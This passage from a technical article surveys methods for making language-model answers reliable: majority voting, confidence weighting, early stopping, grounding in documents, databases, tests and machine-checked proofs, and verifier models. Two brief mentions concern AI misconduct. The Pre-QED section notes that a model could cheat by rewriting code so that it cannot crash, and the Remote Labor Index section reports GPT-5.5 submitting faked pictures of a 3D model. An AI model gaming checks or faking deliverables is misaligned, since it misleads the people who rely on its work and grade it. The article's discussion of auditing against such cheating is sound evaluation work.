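Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning also shrinks the set of questions on which the spread of errors can decide the vote. If at least half the samples are right, the right answer almost always wins, however the wrong ones are distributed. Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half the samples were right on 36.9% of questions with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. When the right answer appeared in only a minority of samples, it won the vote 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. One would expect more concentrated errors to lower this rate, but there were too few such questions to rule out chance.

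Where an operator can choose, the same data support turning on reasoning before sampling more answers. On MATH-500, a single answer from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reasoning was right 94.8% of the time and used about 5,250 tokens. A vote of eight answers without reasoning was right 89.4% of the time and used about 9,600 tokens.

### Weighting the votes by confidence

A plain vote gives every sample equal weight. Confidence-weighted voting gives each sample a confidence score, adds up the scores for each answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. The score might come from asking the model whether its answer is correct, or from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it wrote.

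Weighting votes by confidence can, in principle, greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two possible answers and a model that is right 60% of the time. A plain vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, while a vote that gives right answers twice the weight of wrong ones needs fewer than ten. Real confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones much less cleanly. In tests on nine models without built-in reasoning, the best score let ten weighted samples match about 19 unweighted ones, and it raised accuracy by about 1% at equal sample counts.

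A well-calibrated confidence score can still be useless for weighting votes. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and it scores every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but all the answers to any one question get the same weight, so the scores don't change the result of the vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that the best-calibrated of their four scoring methods was the least useful for voting.

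Althoubi found no reliable gain from weighting votes on newer models. The study tried seven weighting methods on eight set-ups and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat plain voting after a correction for the number of tests. Weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Some scores also changed meaning. For the smaller Qwen3, a high probability on the answer tokens pointed to a correct answer with reasoning off but to an error with reasoning on. The benchmarks had between 83 and 500 questions each, so the study could have missed a gain as small as the 1% in the earlier study. An operator could probably spend the money better elsewhere than on a gain that small.

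There are exceptions outside those 280 combinations. Iwase and colleagues cut off each chain of thought three quarters of the way through and had the model write the rest again. When GPT-OSS-120B had reached the right answer on the 2026 mathematics contest, it reached it again 87.8% of the time, but it repeated a wrong answer only 48.1% of the time. Giving more weight to answers the model reached again achieved nearly the full gain from plain voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. This method may have done better than Althoubi's scores because it generates new text, whereas those scores came from responses the model had already written.

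Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, found a smaller gain without generating any more text. They divided 128 samples into groups of eight and let groups that disagreed internally pass part of their vote to groups with similar reasoning. Accuracy on the broad exam MMLU-Pro rose from 40.7% to 42.2%. The test used a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and few operators would draw 128 samples per question to gain 1.5 points.

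### Agreement as a sign of confidence

A system can also use the share of samples that give the most common answer to decide whether to accept it. For example, it might act when at least 80% of the samples agree and otherwise pass the case to a person. In the original 2022 experiments, accuracy on GSM8K rose with agreement, which supports this approach.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement among samples predicts a correct answer, using 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate computer science class had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question. The correlation between agreement and a correct majority was always positive but weak, between 0.20 and 0.59. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of the GPQA Diamond cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with a chain-of-thought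 prompt, the corresponding error rate was 28%.

Based on Ding's figures, a system that stopped every answer with less than 80% agreement would catch about 29% of GPT-4.1's wrong answers and stop about 17% of its right ones. For GPT-4.1 mini with the prompt, it would catch about 61% of the wrong answers and stop about 27% of the right ones. The same threshold performs very differently on two models from one family, so an operator has to measure the catch rate and the false alarm rate again after changing the model.

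The class members wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding reran 48 of the questions with known versions and again found that GPT-4.1 agreed with itself 89% of the time on average, while its majority answer was right only 48% of the time. These models have no built-in reasoning, and the questions are so hard that the results are weak evidence about routine work. Agreement was a better sign of correctness in Althoubi's tests. With Qwen3's reasoning on, the right answer had more agreement than the wrong one in about 92% to 94% of random right-wrong pairs on MATH-500, and in about 81% to 83% on the other benchmarks.

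Sampled answers sometimes agree for reasons unrelated to their content. Althoubi reports that when Ding shuffled the multiple-choice options, the majority's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. The model had therefore partly been favouring a position on the list. An operator whose system chooses from a list could shuffle it between samples so that a preference for the first option isn't mistaken for confidence.

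Agreement among samples can't expose an error that every sample repeats. Althoubi describes a 2025 study in which Tan and colleagues drew fifteen samples per question and tried to tell wrong answers from correct ones by how much the samples varied. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the method scored 0.88 when the samples differed and 0.46 when they all made the same mistake. The assistant with last year's price list has this problem. More samples from the same model can't reveal its mistake, and a vote among different models helps only if they don't share it.

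### Stopping when the answers agree

Drawing 40 samples is wasteful if the first few all match. Adaptive stopping draws them one at a time, or in small batches, and ends once the leading answer is unlikely to be overtaken. The best-known rule, Adaptive-Consistency (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023), counts the votes for the leader, v₁, and the runner-up, v₂. As *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains, the rule initially treats every possible split between the two as equally likely. The probability that the leader would stay ahead with unlimited sampling is then the share of a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution above one half.

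If all the samples so far agree, this probability is 1 − (1/2)^(v₁+1). Three matching answers give 93.8% and four give 96.9%, so a system with a 95% threshold stops after four. If one sample disagrees, the system needs six that match. It therefore uses only four samples on easy cases and draws more when the answers differ.

Loo reports that this rule is cited as using up to 7.9 times fewer samples while losing less than 0.1% in accuracy. In *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026) replayed recorded answers from three older models to everyday reasoning questions. With a 95% threshold, the rule stopped after an average of 5.1 to 7.6 samples. A low threshold isn't a dependable guarantee. At 70%, the rule always stops after one sample, because a single vote already gives 75%, and in a simulation with eight possible answers it found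 the most common one only half the time.

Huang and colleagues save more by using records of how the model's answers were distributed on earlier questions. In the simplest case, with two possible answers, suppose the model is known to give its favoured answer with probability p₁. To be sure of the favoured answer with probability 1 − δ, the system stops once the leader is ahead by

log((1 − δ)/δ) / log(p₁/(1 − p₁))

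votes, rounded up. For 95% confidence, that means a lead of two if the model favours one answer 90% of the time and a lead of four if it does so 70% of the time. On the everyday questions, where the method had to estimate the pattern from other questions, it stopped after a single sample for two of the three models and after 4.6 for the third. Accuracy was 0.5 to 1.8 points lower than with the 2023 rule. If an error costs $60, as it does for refunds in the customer-service example, losing 1.8 points costs $1.08 per case, which is probably far more than the few samples saved.

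On hard problems, stopping early can lose some of the benefit of voting. Iwase and colleagues tested the 2023 rule at a range of thresholds on three models and four benchmarks, and in two of the twelve model-benchmark pairs it never reached 99% of the gain from plain voting. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) surveys other methods, which set the number of samples from an estimate of the question's difficulty or use the reasoning as well as the answers. Drawing samples one after another also takes longer than drawing them all at once, so a fixed batch of five may be better when a customer is waiting.

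A stopping rule can only identify the answer the model gives most often. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the 2023 rule found that answer at least 99.6% of the time, but its final answers were still wrong on 10% to 14% of the questions. The correct answer was the most common one on 87.6% of questions and among the top two on 93.3%, so on nearly 6% of questions the correct answer came second and lost the vote.

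## Grounding answers in tools and sources

Grounding brings in information from outside the model, so it can give the customer-service assistant this year's price list, which drawing more samples cannot. The table orders four kinds of grounding by how much passing each check establishes.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
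| Retrieved documents | A question and a collection of texts | Passages for the model to answer from | The passages exist | The passage is outdated or off the point, or the model misreads it |
| Database lookup | A key, such as an order number or a title | A matching record, or none | The record agrees on the fields compared | The record is wrong or missing, or the error is in another field |
| Executed code with tests | A program, inputs and expected results | Actual results | The program gives the expected results on those inputs | The program fails on other inputs, or the expected results are wrong |
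| Machine-checked proof | A precise statement and a proof | Acceptance or rejection | The statement holds in every case it covers | The statement differs from what the user meant |

### Retrieved documents

In retrieval, the system searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. For the two returned jackets, it would fetch the price list and the returns policy, so the model would not need to have learned either in training.

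The search usually ranks passages by how closely they match the question, which is a poor guide to whether they are still valid. Last year's price list and this year's have nearly the same wording, so a search over both may well return the old one. An operator can prevent this mistake by limiting the search to documents that were valid on the date of the order.

The model can also misread the right document. It might take the discount from another product's line, or cite a real page of the returns policy for a promise that the page doesn't contain. If the search finds the right passage in 95% of cases and the model reads it correctly in 97% of those, about 92% of answers are based on a correct reading of the right passage. It helps to measure the two rates separately, because a better model won't correct search errors.

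A program can confirm that a quoted sentence appears word for word in the cited document. This check takes little compute and catches invented quotations, but it doesn't show that the sentence supports the answer. Quotations also help reviewers, who can check one highlighted line much faster than they can search the whole policy. Retrieval can therefore make human approval faster even when it leaves the error rate unchanged.

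### Database lookups

A lookup checks specific details in an answer against a record. If the assistant says that order 4417 contained two jackets at $80, a program can fetch the order and check both numbers. This gives a more definite result than checking the answer against a retrieved passage, but a missing record is harder to interpret. The order may not exist, or it may have come through a shop whose sales reach the database a day late.

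Academic citations are a good test of grounding, because models sometimes invent references that look plausible. The detection company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) introduces a set of 2,526 references for comparing programs that look for such citations. Some of the false references have a made-up DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication). Others give a real paper the wrong authors, or change a word or two in its title.

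The researchers compared three approaches. The simplest was a program that only checked whether the DOI existed. In the second, twelve LLMs judged each reference from memory. The third was bibtex-updater, a rule-based program the researchers wrote to compare the details of a reference with bibliographic databases. They then gave some of the models access to databases or to bibtex-updater.

The table shows catch rates and false alarm rates on the main public set. The last column applies those rates to a batch of references in which 2% are false, a share the researchers consider realistic for a conference.

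| Method | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Share of flagged references that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI check only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 on unclear cases | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

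Database access made GPT-5.1 better at catching false references but slightly more likely to flag real ones. In 1,000 references, 20 of them false, it would catch between two and three more false ones and wrongly flag about 66 more real ones. Under the rule for when a check is worthwhile, and ignoring computing costs, adding the databases makes sense only if a missed false reference does more than about 25 times as much harm as a false alarm. A false alarm is not trivial, since it amounts to accusing a named author of making something up.

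The trouble arose because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, although each database covers only part of the literature. Suppose three databases each lack 15% of real papers, independently of one another. At least one will fail to find a real paper 39% of the time, but all three will fail only 0.3% of the time. In practice the gaps overlap, especially for recent papers, so 0.3% is too low. It is still much safer to flag a reference only when every database lacks it or when a record contradicts it, and to send the other unclear cases to a person.

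Sonnet 4.6 had the same problem. Its false alarm rate was 43.1% when it could choose to call bibtex-updater, up from 12.7% when it worked from memory in the same month. With GPT-5.1, the researchers also tried running bibtex-updater on every reference and putting the results in the prompt. This gave a false alarm rate of 14.4%, compared with 47.0% when the model chose whether to call the tool, but the catch rate fell from 98.0% to 84.3%. On a second set of references, the false alarm rates were much closer, at about 26% and 36%. An operator who adds a tool therefore has to test how the model uses it as well as the tool itself.

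The best result came from running bibtex-updater's rules first and passing only the unclear references to a model with tools. This result is probably close to the upper limit for such a combination, because bibtex-updater was developed alongside the test and its rules partly mirror the test's errors. Most of the false references were also made by altering real ones.

The tests from memory show why models need an outside source to check references. Most models easily spotted placeholder authors or a publication date in the future. They did worst on swapped authors and slightly altered titles, where they had to know the exact details of a particular paper. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent for its training data, because it treated unfamiliar papers as invented. In a small trial on 100 references, giving models a larger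 reasoning budget didn't help, as one would expect when they lack the facts they need.

Kim and colleagues also found that changing only the wording of the prompt moved a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 points, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. The ranking did depend on what counts as a false citation. If citing a real paper with the wrong venue counts as harmless, bibtex-updater alone ranks above the combination. An operator has to define a false citation before measuring a catch rate, because the same flag can be correct under one definition and a false alarm under another.

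All these programs check whether the cited work exists and whether its details are right, but none reads the work to see if it supports the sentence that cites it. A reference can therefore pass every lookup and still be attached to a claim that does not appear in the work.

### Executed code with tests

When a model works out a refund in writing, it can make an arithmetic error. If it writes a short program instead, such as 2 × 80 × 0.85 − 6, a computer will reliably return 130. This removes calculation errors but leaves errors in the formula. A program that omits the $6 postage will return $136 every time, and the precision of the answer may make it look more trustworthy than it is.

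Tests catch some of these errors by comparing the program's results with results someone worked out separately. A test that expects $130 for the two jackets would catch the program that forgets postage, but not one that always deducts $24 instead of 15%, because 15% of $160 is $24. That program would refund $210 for three jackets instead of $198. A second test with a different number of jackets would expose the mistake, so a few varied tests are more useful than many similar ones.

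It also matters who writes the tests. If the model wrongly treats postage as refundable in both the program and the expected results, the tests will pass. At least some of the expected results should come from someone who knows the returns policy, or from past refunds that staff have confirmed.

Fuzzing lets programmers search for some errors without working out any expected results. A computer generates huge numbers of inputs, passes each one to the code under test through a small program called a fuzz harness, and checks for crashes. This works well for memory-handling errors, which programmers can set up to cause a crash. It is much less useful for errors that don't cause one, such as a wrongly calculated refund.

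Errors of the second sort, in which software breaks an unwritten rule for how it should behave, are often called logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It compares four ways of using LLMs to look for them, of which the simplest worked best. That result is encouraging for an operator without a specialist team, but the method again relies on a model's judgement instead of a definite pass or fail.

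Fuzzing can also miss crashes because it tries only some of the possible inputs. Certain bugs appear only when an input is tens of megabytes long, which a fuzzer is unlikely to produce. Ruling out such a bug requires proving that no input can trigger it.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. A small kernel checks each step in the same way, whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of LLMs. If the model writes an invalid step, the kernel rejects it and the model has to try again, so the error does no harm. A learned verifier, by contrast, can accept an argument that merely looks right.

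An accepted proof establishes the statement, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the statement is false, since the model may not have found the proof. A system that acts only on proved statements could therefore delay a lot of correct work.

Even with a proof, people still have to check that the statement means what they think it means, but this can be easy. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems, but the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A mathematician can compare that line and its definitions with the formal version and let the computer check the 13 million lines of proof.

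Software rarely has such a short statement of what it should do, and writing one has usually been part of the work of verification. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about twenty person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The project reused the fuzz harnesses that the libraries' developers already had instead of writing new specifications.

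In *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the system first compiles a library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor, adding checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes. It then combines the program with formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and automatically generates a theorem to the effect that the fuzz test always passes. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq checks it. When Claude finds a real bug, it changes the library, and the system generates a new theorem for the corrected version. Because a model could cheat when making changes by rewriting the program so that it trivially can't crash, the project penalised changes to the code, logged them all and audited them.

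The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Each theorem guarantees that the program ends normally, with no memory errors or failed internal checks, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, whereas fuzzing covers only the inputs it tries.

The theorem still covers only what the harness does. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library that reads data in pieces. Its harness opens a file, reads from it once and closes it, and the proof that this never crashes is valid. But the library miscalculates how much data is left. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte file and then asks for 40 more, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. Reading twice is normal, but the harness never does it, so the theorem doesn't cover that case.

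Their remedy is a harness that can turn its input into any sequence of calls the library's rules allow. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that uses the library properly. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges, because the proofs are harder when the prover has to handle sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls.

A proof that a library never crashes also doesn't rule out logic bugs, since the library can still return wrong answers. Some harnesses check for these too, for instance by compressing a file, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original, and a proof then covers that property as well. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude also proved in the same project that the Linux kernel's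 version of the compression program zlib conforms to its published standard. This is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes, and it was possible because a specification of zlib's behavior already existed.

Proofs about software also depend on a description of the machine that runs it. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof, written with AI agents over 102 days, about xv6, a small operating system. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal description of the RISC-V processor. A mistake in that description could make a proof hold for a processor that doesn't exist. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), on jmason.ie, retells the case of a tester who ran a program with Lean proofs 105 million times. The tester found no memory errors in the program's own code, but did find two bugs outside what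 the proofs covered, one of them in the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

When a model writes both the formal description of the code and its proof, another risk is that the description omits the part with the bug. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of the company's programs in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding bugs this way doesn't establish whether the code is correct. Their company sells verification services, so it benefits if readers accept this point, but the xv6 and Lean cases support it.

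For the customer-service assistant, a proof could establish that the refund calculator never pays out more than the customer paid, whatever the order. The assistant still needs a warehouse record to confirm that the customer sent back two jackets, because no proof can establish that, and if the record is wrong, the refund may be wrong too.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results, some checked and some not. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that an unreleased model wrote 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, using computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. The results were verified to different degrees, and OpenAI warned that some of those without a formal proof might contain errors.

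OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction on which the other two depended. A wrong sign is easy to overlook in a long argument, but if the proofs had been fully formalized, a proof checker would have rejected the step that relied on it.

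The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (three of 722) is not a reliable estimate of the error rate, because mathematicians could not have read so many papers in a day. Anyone who wants to build on a manuscript that has no formal proof still has to check the whole argument. If a formal proof covers the main result, the reader can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim.

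## Checking steps and results with a verifier

A long task can fail often even if each step is quite reliable. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and the steps fail independently, it completes thirty steps without an error about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). At 99% per step, it does so about 74% of the time.

In practice, steps don't fail independently, partly because some tasks are harder throughout. An agent that gets 99% of steps right in half its tasks and 91% in the other half still averages 95%, but it completes about 40% of thirty-step tasks without an error. It may also recover from a mistake, for instance after a program returns an error message. However, the model reads its own earlier output, so it may build on a wrong figure. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that its answers also become less reliable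 as this output grows. The 21% is therefore only a rough guide, and an operator has to measure success on whole tasks.

### Scoring the result or each step

An outcome verifier gives a finished answer one score, while a process verifier scores each step towards it. Tests and proof checkers can serve as verifiers when somebody has written down the expected results or a formal statement. A model can serve as a verifier without either, but its scores can be wrong.

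Training data for an outcome verifier is easy to produce when the right answers are known, because a program can label each solution by checking its final answer. A process verifier needs a label for every step. Developers can pay people to label the steps, or have a model finish each solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Many current verifiers are general models that follow written instructions, with no special training as verifiers.

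*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) gives an example in which an outcome verifier and a process verifier should disagree. A customer buys twelve $40 tickets with 5% off each ticket beyond the tenth, so the correct total is $476. The solution first puts the discount at $2 per ticket, then at $0.02, then calculates a total of $478, and finally answers $476. The outcome verifier should accept this solution because the final answer is correct, while the process verifier should reject it because some of the steps are wrong. The rejection is unnecessary if the user needs only the total, but useful if they plan to reuse the method.

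A system has to combine a process verifier's step scores before it can compare whole solutions. The product of the scores is the chance that every step is right, if the scores are calibrated and the steps are independent, but it penalises long solutions. Thirty steps that each score 0.95 have a product of only 0.21. The minimum depends only on the worst step. The 2024 work uses the geometric mean as a milder alternative. If one of those thirty steps scores 0.1 instead, the minimum falls to 0.1, but the geometric mean falls only from 0.95 to 0.88. The minimum is probably the better choice before an irreversible action, since one wrong step can be enough to cause damage.

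In that work, Falcon-40B, an older open model, checked its own steps for relevance, correct arithmetic and consistency with earlier steps. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, picking the best-scored of 40 solutions raised accuracy to 45.9%, from 29.2% for a random solution. Picking the solution with the most probable wording according to the model gave 40.5%, and this simpler method beat the verifiers on three of the nine test sets.

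### Picking the best of several attempts

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) is the best-known comparison of the two kinds of verifier. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a process verifier on about 800,000 human labels of steps in mathematics solutions. Given up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the process verifier picked a correct one on about 78% of problems, compared with 72% for an outcome verifier and 70% for majority voting. The researchers trained the two verifiers on different sets of solutions, so step labels may not explain the whole gap, although a smaller controlled comparison also favoured step labels.

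*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a general model to compare whole attempts at a task. Ordinarily, such a model writes a score for each attempt, and good attempts often tie. The paper's method instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose the model gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, for an average of 4.6. If it gives another attempt an 80% chance of a 5 and a 20% chance of a 4, the average is 4.8. Reporting only the likeliest score would give both attempts a 5.

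In 100 comparisons of a correct and a faulty attempt at one database task, the ordinary judge, scoring from 1 to 5, preferred the correct attempt 12 times, tied 88 times and never preferred the faulty one. Averaging scores on a 20-level scale removed the ties, but it preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the faulty one 23 times. This is an improvement if the system has to pick one of the two. If it could pass the case to a person instead, a tie would be a useful warning.

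GPT-5.5 succeeded on 83.1% of single attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as the verifier and chose one of five attempts at each task, the rate rose to 86.5%. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%, so Gemini captured a little over a third of the possible gain, or about three more tasks. On the software repairs of SWE-Bench Verified, it chose from three attempts, each by a different model, and reached 78.2%, only 1.4 points more than always using the best of the three models.

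To achieve these gains, the standard set-up judged each pair of attempts eight times on each of three criteria. Going from one evaluation to sixteen raised the share of pairs that the verifier ranked correctly from 74.7% to 77.5%. Repetition averages out random variation in the scores, but it doesn't correct errors the verifier makes every time.

Kwok and colleagues also score unfinished attempts and suggest using the scores to stop a failing agent early. However, a rising score is weak evidence of success, because scores also tended to rise with each step in failed attempts (a rank correlation of 0.77, against 0.85 in successful ones).

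### When a verifier catches errors

The share of errors a verifier catches depends heavily on which model made them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge whether the others' solutions were correct. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by the small Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those made by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, while a strong model that misses a case early tends to reason consistently from there.

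Problem difficulty mainly affected the false alarm rate, while the catch rate showed no clear trend. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they reject correct solutions that differ from their own wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the false alarms they examined on hard problems.

A larger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B verifier with OpenAI's GPT-4o added little on very easy problems, on very hard ones, or when a strong model had written the solutions. Neither verifier helped much in those cases, and the small one cost less.

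A verifier can also make a cheaper model good enough. On one group of fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so current catch rates may be quite different, though the patterns for problem difficulty and for the strength of the model being checked also held in a smaller test with reasoning models.

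An operator who upgrades the main model therefore has to test the verifier again. In the customer-service example, the second model catches half the errors and is worth its cost once an error costs more than $3.40. If an upgrade halved the assistant's error rate to 2% and the catch rate fell to 17%, as low as in the mathematics test, that threshold would rise to about $20. The second model would still be worth using on refunds but would save much less.

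The Center for AI Safety tried to replace human graders with AI ones on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. AI graders calibrated on older models overrated Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5 and GPT-5.5 by nearly three, though they ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model. A grader could discover this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape, so even a highly capable verifier would miss it if it saw only the pictures.

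### Sending work back

A system can also use a verifier's objections to improve the work. In the same test, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the delivered files, compared them with the brief and returned them for changes until it accepted them or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety credits this loop with turning extra spending into better work. However, the best agent, Claude Fable 5, delivered acceptable work on only 16.1% of projects. The loop's effect is also unclear because it was introduced at the same time as newer models.

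When an agent fails partway through a task, the system has to decide which step to change and what to do instead. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, show that a stronger model can be a poor guide to choosing these repairs. They took failed attempts by a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, in a simulated household and tested possible repairs by letting a model continue from the changed step. The small agent's chance of success was 25 percentage points lower with repairs chosen from trial runs of the larger Qwen2.5-14B than with repairs chosen from its own runs.

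The larger model sometimes succeeds without a change that the small one needs, so its runs don't show which change matters. Twenty trial runs per repair with the larger model were no more useful than two with the small agent. The loss from testing with the larger model was much smaller, at three points, in simulated retail and airline customer service, where choosing carefully gained only ten points over choosing at random. These agents are weak by current standards, but it seems sensible for any operator to test a retry with the model that will carry it out.

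### Asking separate questions about a draft

Chain-of-Verification gives a model a way to check its own facts. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft to agree with the answers.

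Models often answer a narrow question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a longer text. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York may include Hillary Clinton. When it is then asked separately where Clinton was born, it answers Chicago and can remove her from the list.

The third step works better when the model can't see the draft, because it tends to repeat a mistake it has just read. Llama 65B, an older open model, got 17% of the names right in its ordinary answers to such list questions. This rose to 29% when it wrote and answered its checking questions in one pass with the draft in view, and to 36% when it answered them without the draft.

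The method also removed some correct names. The average list went from 2.95 wrong names to 0.68, a drop of about 77%, and from 0.59 correct names to 0.38, a drop of about 36%. On a harder set of lists, answering every question separately cut the wrong names from 4.05 to 1.52 and removed almost no correct ones.

Dhuliawala and colleagues used no outside sources, so the model could correct only mistakes about things it knew. An operator can correct other mistakes by answering the verification questions from records. The customer-service assistant could ask which discount applied to an order and look up the answer, without showing the draft refund to the model that reads the record.

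### Making a model defend its answer

In prover-verifier deliberation, one model (the prover) defends an answer while another (the verifier) questions it. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), the prover supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. If challenged, the prover must justify that claim or change its answer. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. It can pass all other cases to a person or a stronger model.

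The table shows results on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. The catch and false alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy figures. Any answer that the system doesn't treat as reliable counts as stopped.

| Method | Model calls per question | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, questioned by Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3 | 77% | 84.2% | 47% | 16% |
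| The same pair, with at least one challenge required | about 6 | 65% | 89.9% | 68% | 27% |
| Sonnet 4.6 playing both parts in one call | 1 | 63% | 83.9% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4, questioned by GPT-5.4-mini | about 3 | 43% | 97.6% | 95% | 46% |
| Eight samples from Sonnet 4.6, accepted if all agree | 8 | 72% | 91.5% | 63% | 21% |

The GPT pair let through very few errors but stopped nearly half of the correct answers. That could be worthwhile for large transfers but not for drafted replies. For Sonnet 4.6, requiring a challenge made the check stricter, with results similar to those from eight matching samples. The two methods accepted somewhat different answers, though. Both accepted the answer on 54% of questions, and those answers were right 96.3% of the time.

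Accepted answers can be highly accurate even when the verifier is poor. When Gemini 3.1 Pro defended its answers against a smaller verifier, Flash-Lite, 97.3% of the accepted answers were correct, but so were 90.7% of those not accepted. Most of the accuracy came from the prover, and the verifier mainly blocked correct answers.

A verifier that doesn't understand the subject can do worse than chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Sonnet 4.6 was right on 15.2% of the answers that Haiku accepted, compared with about 22% of the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged what it partly understood and accepted what it couldn't evaluate at all. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, accepted answers were right more often than the rest, at 59.0% compared with 31.0%. An operator can detect this problem by auditing samples of accepted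 and stopped cases and comparing their error rates.

### Voting on each small step

Another way to stop errors from compounding is to split a task into very small steps and vote on each one before going on. Meyerson and colleagues tested this with a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning.

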